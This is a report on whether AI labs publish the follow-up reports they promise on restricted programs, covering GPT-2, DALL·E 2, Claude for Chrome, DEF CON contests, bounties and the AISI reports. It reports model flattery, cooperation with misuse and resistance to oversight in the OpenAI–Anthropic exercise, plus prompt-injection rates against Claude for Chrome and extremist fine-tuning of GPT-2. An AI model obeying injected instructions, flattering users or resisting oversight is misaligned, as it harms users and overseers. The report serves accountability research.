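# Follow-up reports that AI labs promise on restricted programs: whether they appear and what they disclose

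## What a promised follow-up report is and how to check one

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, sometimes give a new model only to a few dozen organisations or to hired testers, and promise to report to the public later. A follow-up report is the promised public account of what the restricted program or test found. Labs have made such promises since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. Anthropic made a prominent one in April 2026, when it gave an unreleased model to selected organisations under the name Project Glasswing.

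### Why labs restrict access

Several recent restrictions concern cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws helps both owners repair them and intruders exploit them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the program of that name, reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to soon reach people who would use them less carefully. It wanted defenders to have a head start, so it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

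OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from someone about to patch the code or someone about to attack it, and that the wording alone doesn't show which. OpenAI therefore began vetting users as well as screening requests, and loosening the model's refusals for users it had approved.

This policy is generally called "differential access". *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) divides it into three levels: promoting a model widely when its abilities carry little risk, managing access when the risk is moderate, and denying access by default, with exceptions for a select few defenders, when the risk is highest. Managed access takes a lot of administration, and denial by default keeps the model from most of the people it could protect. No restriction can fully stop an attacker who steals a model or uses a slightly less capable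 one that is openly available.

Governments can also prompt these restrictions. In June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), OpenAI limited access to its model GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request. At first, only about 20 customers approved by the administration could use it, and OpenAI did not name them.

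### Why the later report matters

When a lab sells a model openly, anyone who doubts the lab's account can try the model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that AI companies have and outsiders lack, including access to the model, training data, internal documentation and logs of how people use the system. Access to the model matters because it lets outsiders test the model directly on inputs they choose, and most people who might want a copy can't afford to train one. The logs are the main source on how a system behaves in practice. In a restricted program, the public cannot run the model, and the lab and its partners keep the logs.

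Outside scrutiny of AI is limited even without such restrictions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a program is restricted, outside assessors can't use the product and have only the public information, which the lab writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits some developers with a high degree of openness but finds that the public and policymakers generally know little about how companies develop, test and deploy the most advanced models. The program's users could report on it themselves, but the lab chose them, they may have signed confidentiality terms, and each sees only part of the program.

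### The terms

A restricted program is any pilot, preview or deployment in which only chosen people or organisations may use a model. A pilot is a trial that the lab intends to learn from before it expands, changes or ends the program. OpenAI called Trusted Access for Cyber a pilot in February 2026, and three months later it offered a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in what it called a "limited preview". Labs choose these labels themselves, and readers cannot tell from a label how many users there are or how long the restriction will last.

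Red-teaming is testing in which people or models deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains that people now use the word for every kind of AI testing, although red-teaming is one phase of a larger process. So a lab that promises to publish "our red-teaming results" may mean the results of a week of attacks by hired experts or of its entire test programme.

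A system card, or model card, is the document a lab publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) traces the form to a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a short document to accompany a trained model. Anthropic's cards are much longer, at 124 pages for its Claude 4 models and 244 for Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public (University of Maryland, *The Deferral Trap*).

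Even a card of that length cannot replace a follow-up report, because it comes out at launch and covers what the lab knew by then. Samadi compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and found far more in them about tests before launch than about what happened afterward. Few labs published incident rates, failure patterns or monitoring figures. A follow-up report on a pilot should include these, since labs run pilots to see what real users do.

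### The parts of a promise

Whether anyone can hold a lab to its promise depends on who made it, what the report will cover, when it is due, and which escape clauses apply. An escape clause is wording that lets a lab publish less, or later, without breaking its promise. For example, Anthropic's Glasswing promise was to report publicly within 90 days on what the company had learned, and on the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made "that can be disclosed".

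OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) promises a follow-up report on a clear subject but gives no date. The company wrote that early testers had already used GPT-5.5-Cyber to attack critical systems as an exercise and to confirm serious flaws, and that it would document this work in "a future technical deep-dive as part of responsible disclosure". Without a date, the report can never be called late. Because it is tied to responsible disclosure, its publication could also depend on software maintainers, who have no deadline either.

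Suppose a lab ends the announcement of a pilot with the sentence "We will share learnings with the community in the coming months, where appropriate." Fourteen months later its website has nothing on the pilot, and a journalist asks whether the lab has broken its promise. The lab's spokesperson could reply that an engineer already shared some results with the community at a closed industry meeting, that more will follow and "the coming months" set no deadline, and that the lab judged it inappropriate to publish the remaining results. Each reply is consistent with the sentence, and the spokesperson may sincerely believe all of them. Because there is no date after which the promise counts as broken, no observer can establish that the lab failed to keep it.

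A stricter version would be: "By 30 September we will publish on our website how many organisations used the model, how many flaws they confirmed and how many of those they had fixed by 31 August, and we will list anything we leave out, with the reason." On 1 October anyone could check the website to see whether the lab had done it. This wording makes clear what would count as failure, though it doesn't guarantee that the numbers are true, and a lab could still give a lazy reason for an omission. It also rightly allows omissions, since no lab can know in spring which flaws will still be too dangerous to describe in autumn.

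*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on the commitments they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The commitments contained no "decidable criteria" for whether a company had done enough, so the researchers had to write their own first. They recommend that a commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show completion.

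Promises that set no date for a report can cause disputes over whether it was late. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to "publicly report" what their models could do and what risks they posed. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a six-page one three weeks later, and that British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Google was not late on a literal reading, since the promise set no date, but the ordinary reading seems better, and on that reading it was late because people need the information when they start to use the model. A deadline such as "within a month of release" would have prevented the dispute.

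### Five questions

Judging a promised report on five separate questions is fairer than calling the promise "kept" or "broken", because a lab can publish on time and still disclose almost nothing.

1. Did a report appear? The title does not matter, and a blog post counts if it is public and deals with the program in question. A private briefing to a government does not count, however thorough.

2. Was it on time? Only a promise with a date allows a yes or a no. Without one, all that an outsider can record is how long the public waited. An interim update before the deadline may or may not satisfy the promise, depending on what the lab said the report would contain.

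3. Did it cover what the lab promised? The comparison has to use the promise as the lab first worded it, preferably from an archived copy, because web pages change. The page on which Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 now opens with a notice dated October.

4. Can outsiders check its figures? Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Some figures allow it: a reader can look up a software flaw that has an entry in a public catalogue. Other figures rest on the lab's word, or on the word of an outside reviewer who saw the underlying material. A figure that nobody can check may still be correct.

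5. Was it corrected or updated? Restricted programs go on after the report, and models change. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A dated correction is a good sign, since it means that somebody went back to the numbers.

### Reasons to withhold

Labs have good reasons to withhold some findings. Attackers can use a public description of a flaw until the software's maintainer has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. In its first update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic cited the software industry's long-standing convention of disclosing a flaw 90 days after its discovery. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic had at first published only hashes, short codes that let outsiders confirm later that a document has not changed.

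Labs may also withhold details to protect their partners' confidentiality. A bank that lets a model search its systems has not necessarily agreed to make the findings public, and Wang and colleagues note that a company may lack the authority to publish what it has shared with governments or other firms. Another reason is to prevent misuse. Brundage and colleagues report that labs already hold back details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and expect labs to say less about safeguards too, to avoid helping people get round them.

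Other reasons mainly serve the lab. It may not want rivals to learn how it got its results. The program may have found little, or the model may have done something embarrassing. Trade secrets fall between the two groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that protecting them sometimes requires secrecy, but adds that this secrecy makes independent study harder. Brundage and colleagues note that public information seldom reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments even when outsiders with inside access conduct them.

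Outside readers can't tell these reasons apart, because each leads to the same omission. If a report omits how many flaws the partners found and have not yet fixed, the lab may fear that the number would encourage attackers, its contracts may forbid publication, or the number may be embarrassing. More than one reason can apply, and the lab has withheld the information that would show which do. Anthropic cited the disclosure convention as its reason for not discussing individual flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the same omission by writing that the company "just says 'trust us'".

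Outsiders can still narrow the possibilities a little. The name of a vulnerable program can help an attacker far more than a total across hundreds of programs can, so security is a much better reason for withholding the name than the total. Outsiders can also compare labs. Wang and colleagues grant that complete openness about how companies guard their models against theft would weaken the protection. Yet at least one company had published something about each of the measures they looked for in that area, which suggests that the others could disclose more.

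The most direct remedy is to have an outside reviewer read the full report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and discussed the redactions made for the public version. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions it marked. The public still has to trust METR, but METR is not the company that made the promise.

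### When no report turns up

Failing to find a report does not prove that the company never published one. Wang and colleagues searched by hand and with an AI search tool, went through hundreds of documents, and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each of 30 points. A 0 means that their search found no document good enough to show that the company had done what that point describes. The company may have done it and published nothing, or the search may have missed what it published. The researchers note that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep.

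Journalists have this problem too. The newsletter Obsolete had to amend an article reporting that Anthropic had released a model without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight the change to the commitment, but a marked-up PDF linked from that page discussed it. Research on outside testing has a similar limitation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) bases its proposed access levels on public information and acknowledges that they may not match the access companies actually give.

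The defensible entry for a missing report is "not found", with the date of the search. How strongly that entry suggests the report doesn't exist depends on how specific the promise was. If the lab named a title, a place and a date, and the report isn't there a month after that date, it very probably does not exist. If the lab only promised to share learnings at some point, an empty search is almost no evidence, because the searcher doesn't know what to look for or where. A lab that has kept its promise can easily remove the doubt by adding a link to the report beneath the original announcement.

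## Staged releases, limited previews and pilots

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cited concerns that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce abuse and spam in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could build the same model. It also promised, "We will further publicly discuss this strategy in six months."

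That sentence has a date but very little content, and a short blog post would have satisfied it. In May 2019 OpenAI made the promise more demanding. In an update on the same page, it undertook to share at the six-month mark "a fuller analysis of language models' societal implications and our heuristics for release decisions". It also set out its method. It would publish the four sizes of GPT-2 one after another, starting with the smallest, and look at the effects of each before going on. Meanwhile it would lend the larger sizes to outside researchers. It released the second size, with 355 million parameters, at once. (OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower counts for the same models.)

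The six months ended on 14 August. OpenAI's follow-up post, *GPT-2* (2019), is dated 20 August, so on the strictest reading it was six days late. OpenAI released three things with the post: the third model size (774 million parameters), a template contract for labs that want to share models, and the promised report. It published the final version of the report in November, when it released the full model.

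According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some AI researchers thought OpenAI's original decision to restrict GPT-2 was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. By November the restriction protected much less than it had in February, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 and one group of students had published a similar model. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

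### What the partners found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes agreements with four research institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believe GPT-2's text, and CTEC, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon was working on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how well statistical methods can recognise the model's output.

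Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her collaborator Miles McCain first tested readers on articles that a person had selected from GPT-2's output. In the results OpenAI gave in August, 72% of one group of readers judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Selecting articles by hand is realistic, since propagandists would do it too, but the results don't show how good the model's unselected output is.

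For the November report, Kreps and McCain tested the models without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all continuing the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a script removed stray advertisements and similar text. Two hundred people per model, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a 1-to-10 scale. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that the small increase made it "more inclined to release" the full model.

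The survey supports that conclusion only weakly. With 200 readers per model, it could easily miss a real difference of 0.19 points, and Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. The full model also produced more of the stories that readers rated highest: 19 readers gave it top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million model. Anyone running a disinformation campaign can discard the bad stories, so the best ones matter more than the average. The survey's only clear jump was between the 355-million and 774-million models, and OpenAI had already released the larger of these in August. An earlier test with hand-picked stories found a difference in the same direction, about 66% credible against 75%. All the stories in the survey were based on a single news article, and the researchers tested the models one after another, so differences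 between the groups of readers may have affected the scores.

In their comments, many readers noted errors or missing sources but still rated the story credible because it sounded plausible. A few suspected "fake news", but nobody suggested that a machine had written it.

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) published the research in a political science journal a year later as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, along with the data and code needed to repeat the analysis. The article added the finding that reading the generated stories did little to change people's views on policy. This is relevant because OpenAI had restricted GPT-2 partly out of concern that it might make disinformation cheaper to produce, and a believable story may not persuade its readers. The article discloses that Kreps and McCain got early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage worked for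 OpenAI.

CTEC's researchers tested whether an extremist group could use GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned (further trained) separate copies of the model on manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works. Each copy then generated about 50 passages beginning with "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The researchers had no good way to score ideology directly, so they counted characteristic words and used software to sort the passages by topic. The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and the passages mostly separated along ideological lines. However, the white supremacist copy produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out its opponents' arguments to rebut them.

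This shows that the misuse was technically possible in 2019 for someone who could fine-tune a model. CTEC had not yet tried the passages on readers, so it was unclear whether they would have recruited anybody. CTEC planned to survey experts and lay people and to have linguists analyse the passages closely. OODA Loop's *GPT-3, Neural Language Models and The Risks of Radicalization* (2022) notes that CTEC published an evaluation of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in 2020, again with access provided by OpenAI.

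### Detection

OpenAI did most of the report's detection work itself. Its simplest detector classified texts by the words and word pairs they contained. On text generated by sampling each word from a model's whole vocabulary, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector, built by fine-tuning a different language model, reached about 95% on the largest model's output. Its accuracy depended heavily on the sampling method. Words can also be sampled from only the likeliest candidates, and a detector trained on text generated one way could do no better than chance on text generated another way. Training on text from a more varied sampling method largely fixed this. Short texts were harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 English words.

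OpenAI thought a working detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose a site has a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human-written and machine-written posts. It will catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 of the others, so more than four in five of the posts it flags will be human-written. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI therefore advised platforms to combine detectors with human judgement and account data, such as how fast an account posts.

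CTEC ran its extremist passages through Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that fine-tuning made them much harder to detect. But Grover almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so CTEC suggested that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network could justify suspicion. The argument is sound if the false alarm rate is close to zero. However, the method depends on distinguishing a rate of zero from one in a hundred, and CTEC's sample was too small to do that.

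### What the report left unsettled

OpenAI delivered least fully on its promise to share its heuristics for release decisions. Solaiman and colleagues list what influenced them: little evidence of misuse, many beneficial uses, the partners' findings, and the likelihood that others would build the same model anyway. They don't state what credibility score, or how much misuse, would have stopped the November release. They concede that weighing harms against benefits before publication was difficult and that the field has an "urgent need" for principled frameworks. They also had no settled way to compare how easily people could misuse two models, and no standard method for measuring bias.

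The November version has appendices from only two of the four partners, Cornell and Middlebury, and still describes the Oregon and Texas projects as work in progress. In August OpenAI had written that research from all four would factor into its release decisions. It released the full model without publishing anything from Oregon or Texas, and filled part of the gap with its own bias tests, which it called far from exhaustive.

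OpenAI acknowledged that its evidence on misuse was limited. It monitored public forums and found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that they were writing the code to do so. It could not see what criminal groups or governments were doing in private, though it knew that several governments had experimented with such models. Even if there was almost no misuse, that wouldn't show whether the nine-month delay had prevented it or the model had never been very dangerous.

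Still, GPT-2's staged release compares well with most later restricted programs. The report arrived roughly on time and went far beyond the original promise to discuss the strategy. OpenAI also corrected it publicly. The first version had suggested that the 774-million-parameter model sometimes wrote better than the full one, and a note in the November version withdrew this as a general finding. Most importantly, OpenAI eventually released the full model, so anyone who doubted the detection figures could rerun the tests.

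### DALL·E 2

In April 2022 OpenAI opened a preview of DALL·E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions, to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. According to a Vox article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI had let companies use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still examining it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had told Vox that perhaps this should change. With DALL·E 2, the company put research before commercial use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it wanted "to figure out how to minimize the downsides" and hoped for a product launch that summer.

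OpenAI did not explicitly promise a report on the preview. The risk document it published at the start, which the AI Incident Database quotes, presented "initial findings" from an "ongoing Preview". That wording gave readers reason to expect later findings, but did not specify when or where they would appear.

Some follow-up figures appeared quickly. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported on 18 May that users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI's systems or users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations of its rules. That is no more than about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The post does not give the number of downloaded or shared images. If it was all 3 million, there would have been at most about 1,500 flagged images and 450 confirmed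 violations, but the true numbers were probably much lower. The figures exclude rule-breaking images that were never flagged, so they measure only the violations OpenAI caught.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would admit up to 1,000 new users a week. On 20 July 2022, it began inviting a million people and selling credits. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), which announced this expansion, describes what OpenAI had learned from the preview under four headings: misuse, harmful images, bias and monitoring. For instance, OpenAI had begun to reject uploaded photographs with realistic faces, made its filters more accurate, and changed how the system handles requests that mention a person without specifying race or gender. In a separate post, OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to describe the images as diverse after this last change.

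These are measures OpenAI took, and it gave no numbers for them apart from the diversity figure. The July announcement has no new rate of flagged images, though the rate would have been more informative after another two months and many thousands of new users. By September, when OpenAI removed the waiting list, over 1.5 million people were making more than 2 million images a day, enough to match the total in Jang's post in less than two days. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of software projects, shows that as of April 2025 OpenAI had not changed the risk document's repository since 20 July 2022, the date of the paid launch.

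OpenAI's September announcement, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), now lists the paid launch under June, although the launch announcement is dated 20 July. An older copy of the September post has the correct month, July. The mistake doesn't matter here, but if a report had a deadline, a one-month error could make a late report look punctual.

OpenAI later began including this kind of information in its system cards. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) has a section on what the company learned from early access to the model.

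### Voice Engine, GPT-4o's voice mode and Claude for Chrome

Voice Engine is an OpenAI model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. In March 2024 OpenAI described early tests with a small group of partners and wrote that these, together with public discussion, would help it make "a more informed decision about whether and how to deploy this technology at scale". It gave examples of the partners' uses, such as reading aloud to children and restoring speech to a patient who had lost it, but set no date for the decision and did not promise to publish the test results. A year later TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was still testing the model with a limited set of partners and had not released it widely. Holding back a voice-cloning tool may well have been the right choice, but because OpenAI had promised only to make a decision, it could decide against a release, or delay the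 decision for years, without telling anyone.

The promise about GPT-4o's voice mode was far more specific. On 30 July 2024 OpenAI began giving a small group of paying ChatGPT users a mode for spoken conversation with the model, and said it would publish a detailed report on the model's abilities, limitations and safety tests in early August. The report, the GPT-4o system card, came out on 8 August. It describes work by more than 100 outside testers and includes at least one unfavourable finding, that in rare cases during testing the model suddenly began to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices and running a second program that stops the conversation if the model's voice departs from the preset one.

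OpenAI published the promised safety report on GPT-4o on time, but the limited release had begun only nine days earlier, so the report could include little about it. The report covered tests from before the launch. The text version of GPT-4o had been in public use since May, so most users had access to the model nearly three months before the safety report came out.

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome pilot, which began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers, is unusual because the company published an unflattering failure rate on the first day. The browser extension lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the model obeys them as if they came from the user. Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, of which 23.6% succeeded without special protections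 and 11.2% with them. The company wanted to bring such rates "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension widely.

In November 2025 Anthropic extended access to all subscribers on its most expensive plan. It reported that about 1% of attacks on its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in the browser, and said this was still a meaningful risk. In December it opened the extension to all paying subscribers. The fall from 11.2% to 1% is probably a real improvement, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic changed the test as well as the model and used an attacker that adapts its methods. The pilot could also show how often real users met such attacks and what happened to them, but neither rate measures this, because both come from attacks that Anthropic staged.

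### Dates, documents and launches

The two promises with dates, for GPT-2 and GPT-4o's voice mode, were both followed by substantial reports within about a week of the due date. A lab may announce a date because its report is nearly finished, as OpenAI probably did for voice mode on 30 July 2024, and in that case the deadline did not cause the report to appear. GPT-2 is better evidence that deadlines work, because OpenAI committed itself six months ahead, before it had published any partner research, and could not have known what it would have to report.

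Naming a report's contents in advance also lets readers check whether they were delivered. OpenAI wrote in May 2019 that it would share its heuristics for release decisions, so a reader can look for them and see that they are thin. Readers cannot check the lessons of the DALL·E 2 preview this way because OpenAI never specified which ones it would share.

A commercial launch gives a lab a reason to publish, because customers and journalists want to know whether the product is safe. The launches of DALL·E 2 and Claude for Chrome led the labs to publish information that no deadline required. Voice Engine had no wide launch, and no comparable account of its trial appeared. Launch publications have a drawback, though, because a lab will naturally emphasize the protections it has added. When DALL·E 2 became a paid product, for example, OpenAI listed improvements but gave no new violation rate.

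GPT-2 does not fit this commercial explanation, since OpenAI was giving the model away. OpenAI had presented the restriction as an experiment in how to publish AI research, and without a report it would hardly have counted as one. Later previews ended in a product, and a lab could call them a success without publishing what it learned. Five cases, four of them from one company, are too few to separate these influences with confidence.

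## Reports after red-teaming exercises

A lab owns the results of a preview it runs, but red-teaming often brings in outsiders, and who may publish depends on the terms they accepted. At a public contest, the organisers collect the data and write the report, sometimes with the companies whose models people attacked. Testers whom a lab invites to a bounty programme, which pays for reported flaws, may have to sign a confidentiality agreement that leaves publication to the lab. A government institute that tests a model before release does so under an agreement with the lab, and officials may want to keep some findings secret for national security. When two labs test each other's models, each can write about the other's only because the other granted access.

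### The DEF CON contests

In August 2023 three organisations, SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence, invited visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas to attack chatbots. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes to try as many of 21 challenges as they could, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake or say that a made-up city exists. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organisers counted 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than the 165,000 in the headline.

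They also set dates for four releases. Researchers who wanted to publish in February 2024 would get cleaned data in September 2023. In October, Humane Intelligence, NIST and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, would publish a first paper on how the exercise related to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. A transparency report, prepared with the companies, was due in February 2024, and the full dataset would become public that August.

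The transparency report came out about five weeks late. ITPro Today reported that industry and civil society groups released it on a Wednesday, and *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), which discusses the report, is dated Wednesday 3 April. It is unconfirmed whether the organisers delivered the other three items on time.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprinted the report's summary, lists the areas of interest as information integrity, privacy and societal harm. The contest covered only text, and Humane Intelligence's researchers cautioned that public red-teaming cannot replace other safeguards. The report did not claim to settle how common such failures are. Participants were trying to make the models fail, so their success rate doesn't show how often a model fails an ordinary user.

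The plan to give researchers the data months before the official report was a good one. The companies helped prepare the report and may have influenced what it emphasised, but anyone else with the conversations could count the failures independently.

The organisers of the 2024 contest made publication part of its design. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants in 2023 had looked for single examples of bad behaviour, but in 2024 they had to write reports showing a pattern. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme decided whether each report justified a change to the model's documentation. Participants earned cash for showing that the documentation had left out something the public needed to know about the model.

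The vendor judged complaints about its own product, which is an obvious weakness. To address this, AI Village said in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that independent experts would mediate disputes. It also promised that all data from the event would be public "shortly after DEF CON". The paper on the contest's lessons appeared in October 2024, about two months after the event, which is quick for this kind of research.

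### OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI launched a red-teaming contest for the smaller model the same day on the data science platform Kaggle, with a $500,000 prize fund. OpenAI wrote that when the contest ended it would publish a report and an open evaluation dataset based on the findings it had validated, but it set no date for either.

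Participants could submit up to five findings, according to a copy of the contest text headed *Red‑Teaming Challenge*. Each had to be reproducible and describe a previously unreported problem. The stated aim was to help shape future safety benchmarks for the open-source community, and the dataset was the most direct way to do that. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, also noted the emphasis on "novel" vulnerabilities. That emphasis makes sense for a contest, but it means that even a complete report would give little information about how often known problems still occur.

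Ndurner, a participant, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest closed with a symposium where the winners presented their work. A search on 6 December 2026, sixteen months after the launch, found neither the final report nor the dataset. This is some evidence that the dataset was not released, because a dataset meant for general use is only useful if people can find it.

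Some of the information is public anyway. At least one team posted its write-up on Kaggle, and because the model is downloadable, other researchers can try to reproduce the winners' findings. But they cannot work out which submissions OpenAI accepted as valid or why it rejected the others. Developers also lack a standard set of tests drawn from the whole contest to run on their next model.

### Invited bounties

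OpenAI ran two biology bounties in 2025 on much stricter terms. One covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and the other covered GPT-5. OpenAI vetted the applicants and offered $25,000 to the first to get past the model's safeguards on all ten test questions about biological and chemical hazards. OpenAI stated in its calls for applicants that a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications.

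There is a strong case for keeping the prompts and outputs secret, since a working attack could help someone obtain dangerous information. But "findings" is broad enough that, on a plain reading, a biologist could not say publicly that the safeguards were weak, even without describing how to defeat them, or that serious attempts to defeat them had failed. The public can therefore learn about the outcome only from OpenAI.

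A lab could publish the number of testers it admitted, the hours they spent, how many succeeded, and whether it fixed the problems before or after release, without revealing how the attacks worked. The DEF CON organisers published their counts within weeks. Publishing a success count for a biology bounty would carry some risk, because attackers would learn that the safeguards can be bypassed. That is a reason to wait until the lab has fixed the flaw, but a much weaker reason to withhold the count permanently.

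### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the early summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company published its results on 27 August in a report whose title begins *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting oversight. OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered areas such as how the models rank conflicting instructions and how often they make up facts.

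Both labs reported faults in their own models as well as each other's. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more errors. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with misuse, but judged that o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. Except for o3, every model Anthropic tested, including its own, showed some degree of flattery.

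Anthropic's praise for o3 is more credible than praise from OpenAI would have been, because a company has a commercial reason to find faults in a rival's model. But each company was also under pressure to be lenient, because it knew the other was about to publish. Each used tests it had developed while working on its own models, so differences between the two companies' scores need careful interpretation.

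The exercise covered models already on sale, so it gave the public no information before a launch. The companies had not publicly promised the exercise, and they revealed it and its results together. If they had dropped it in July, outsiders would have had no reason to look for a report. Both companies called it a pilot, and it is unclear whether they have repeated it.

### The joint government reports of 2024

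The fullest public accounts of testing before release came from the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI). In November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes published a technical report on the model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had tested it and given Anthropic their first findings before its release on 22 October.

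The report covers biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. It names the test sets, describes the tools the model was given and lists what the testers would do differently. In biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except questions about tables in research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

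The report states that UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings. This disclosure is useful because it tells readers that the tests took place and that the published results are incomplete. The institutes also planned "more extensive post-deployment evaluations as enabled by their agreements" with AI companies, but this plan had no date and was conditional on what the agreements allowed. Judging by the titles, UK AISI's list of its posts up to October 2026 includes no later report on that model.

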